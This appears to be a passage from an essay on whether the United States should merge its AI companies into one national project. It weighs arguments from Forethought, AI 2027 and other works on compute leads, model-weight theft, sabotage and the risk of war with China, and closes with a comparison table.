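One argument for merging is that the combined project would have more chips than any of its parts, so it should move faster and leave China further behind. Forethought adds that a longer lead could make the race less dangerous, since the country in front would have time to stop and work on safety. In *AI 2027*, the merger makes up for OpenBrain's safety slowdown.

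Forethought then lists what could cancel the gain. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing projects could mean fewer new ideas. With the same exponent of 0.4, a merger that multiplies compute by 2.5 makes research only about 44 per cent faster. If the merged project became 30 per cent less productive, it would be no faster than OpenBrain alone. A loss of that size seems plausible when five rival companies have to combine their staff, software and chips within weeks.

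If the United States pools its compute first, China could also respond by pooling its own, and might do so faster. In *AI 2027*, China has already pooled by the time Washington merges its companies, so the merger can't provoke it. As of late 2026, Beijing has given no public order to pool, and an American merger might still prompt one.

If neither country had pooled and the shares were otherwise those of August 2027 in the story, OpenBrain would have 8 times DeepCent's compute, and its lead would grow by about 17 days a month. A US merger would raise the ratio to 20 and the growth to about 21 days a month. If China then pooled, the ratio would drop to between 5 and 6.7 and the growth to between 14 and 16 days a month, which is worse for the United States than if neither country had pooled.

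The merger would still help the United States for a while. In *AI 2027*, China needs about eight months after the order to put most of its pooled project in place. Four extra days a month over that time would extend the US lead by about a month, and China would then need at least eleven months to win it back. A possible Chinese response is therefore a weak objection if the takeoff lasts only a year or so. It is much stronger if the takeoff lasts several years, because the temporary gain runs out and the worse ratio remains.

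Forethought also argues that a government may find it politically harder to stop at the dangerous moment, however long its lead, if it justified the merger by the need to beat China. One ending of *AI 2027* avoids this problem because the committee votes to slow down before the merger. In the other ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, largely because DeepCent is only about two months behind and the United States could lose its lead if it paused.

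### Theft and sabotage

One extra month is small compared with the roughly four months China gains in *AI 2027* by stealing Agent-2. A merger's effect on security could therefore matter more than its effect on compute.

Those who want the government in charge think private companies can't protect their models. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Aschenbrenner lists extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure rooms and physical protection for data centres among the measures needed. These would be much simpler to apply to one project than to five.

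Forethought replies that the government could provide or require the same protection for several companies. In *AI 2027*, the White House provides such protection by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team months before any merger. A single project would have fewer security systems to get wrong, but it would be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and with more resources. If the project grew large enough, its extra staff and buildings could give spies more ways in than several smaller companies would.

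Forethought concludes that a single project would be harder to steal from, but that China would also try harder to steal from it. It suspects that merging projects would do more to protect models from weaker thieves than from China. The logic seems right to me, but the size of both effects is unknown.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, focuses on the other danger, sabotage. It argues that a state trying to dominate AI alone should expect its rivals to disable the project, at first through covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case by striking data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. On this view, a national project undermines itself because a more open bid for dominance gives rivals more reason to attack.

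Pavel and colleagues describe how this could lead to war. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees the American lead growing and fears falling behind for good, as Japan did before Pearl Harbor. It then takes drastic action, perhaps threatening Taiwan. Forethought also mentions a blockade of Taiwan as a possible Chinese response to an American merger.

But in Pavel and colleagues' scenario, China reacts to the American lead, changes in the American military and the denial of advanced chips, even though no American companies merge. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a frightened General Secretary also offers concessions without an American merger. A merger would add to the provocation by lengthening the lead or making the intention more obvious, but keeping the companies separate wouldn't remove it. American officials have also talked about a Manhattan Project for AI since 2024 without any visible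 Chinese move to pool compute, though talk is much less alarming than a merger.

Pavel and colleagues point out two restraints on China that Japan lacked in 1941, its nuclear weapons and its close ties to the world economy. They add that an attack makes sense only if losing a few key sites would stop the other side. This gives a merged project a reason to keep its chips in many places. Berg and Ho's single site would be an obvious target, while a strike on one of OpenBrain's campuses would leave the rest running. To cancel the benefit of merging, cyberattacks would need to slow the merged project by about 30 per cent more than they would have slowed OpenBrain alone. In *AI 2027*, the American attacks on DeepCent reach a comparable level only after months of effort.

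Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too much power to one project closely tied to the government. Aschenbrenner instead fears a chief executive controlling AI powerful enough to overthrow the state, and he puts more trust in the constitution and the military chain of command. Forethought stresses that it is very unsure, and that a well-designed single project could be better than several badly regulated ones. It suggests one design that would pool compute only for the first stage of training and for safety tests, then share models nearly as good as the best ones with companies that would adapt and sell them.

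The table compares these works with *AI 2027*.

| Work | Who pools | When | How much | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | China, then the US in one ending | From mid-2026; November 2027 | 75% of China's compute by August 2027; 71% of America's | China's pooling cuts the compute ratio from 8 to 2.7; the US merger raises it to 6.7 |
| Aschenbrenner | The US, with allies | Late 2026 to 2028 | Every available chip | A clear lead, if security holds |
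| Berg and Ho | The US | By the end of 2027 | 27 million H100e | The largest US project gets 4–5 times the compute; no estimate for China |
| *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* | China, while the US limits its leading company | Late 2026 | Available resources, no figure | China gains a slight edge, then progress stalls |
| Pavel and colleagues, "The New '90s" | The US government controls development, with no merger | No date | No figure | Rivals trail by more than a year |
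| Predd and colleagues, six games | China, by assumption; US players mostly support their companies | A 12-month Chinese programme | 200 billion dollars | Players disagree on whether being first gives a lasting advantage |
| Forethought | The US and its allies, as a possibility | No date | All Western compute | Unclear, because China may pool, steal or sabotage in reply |
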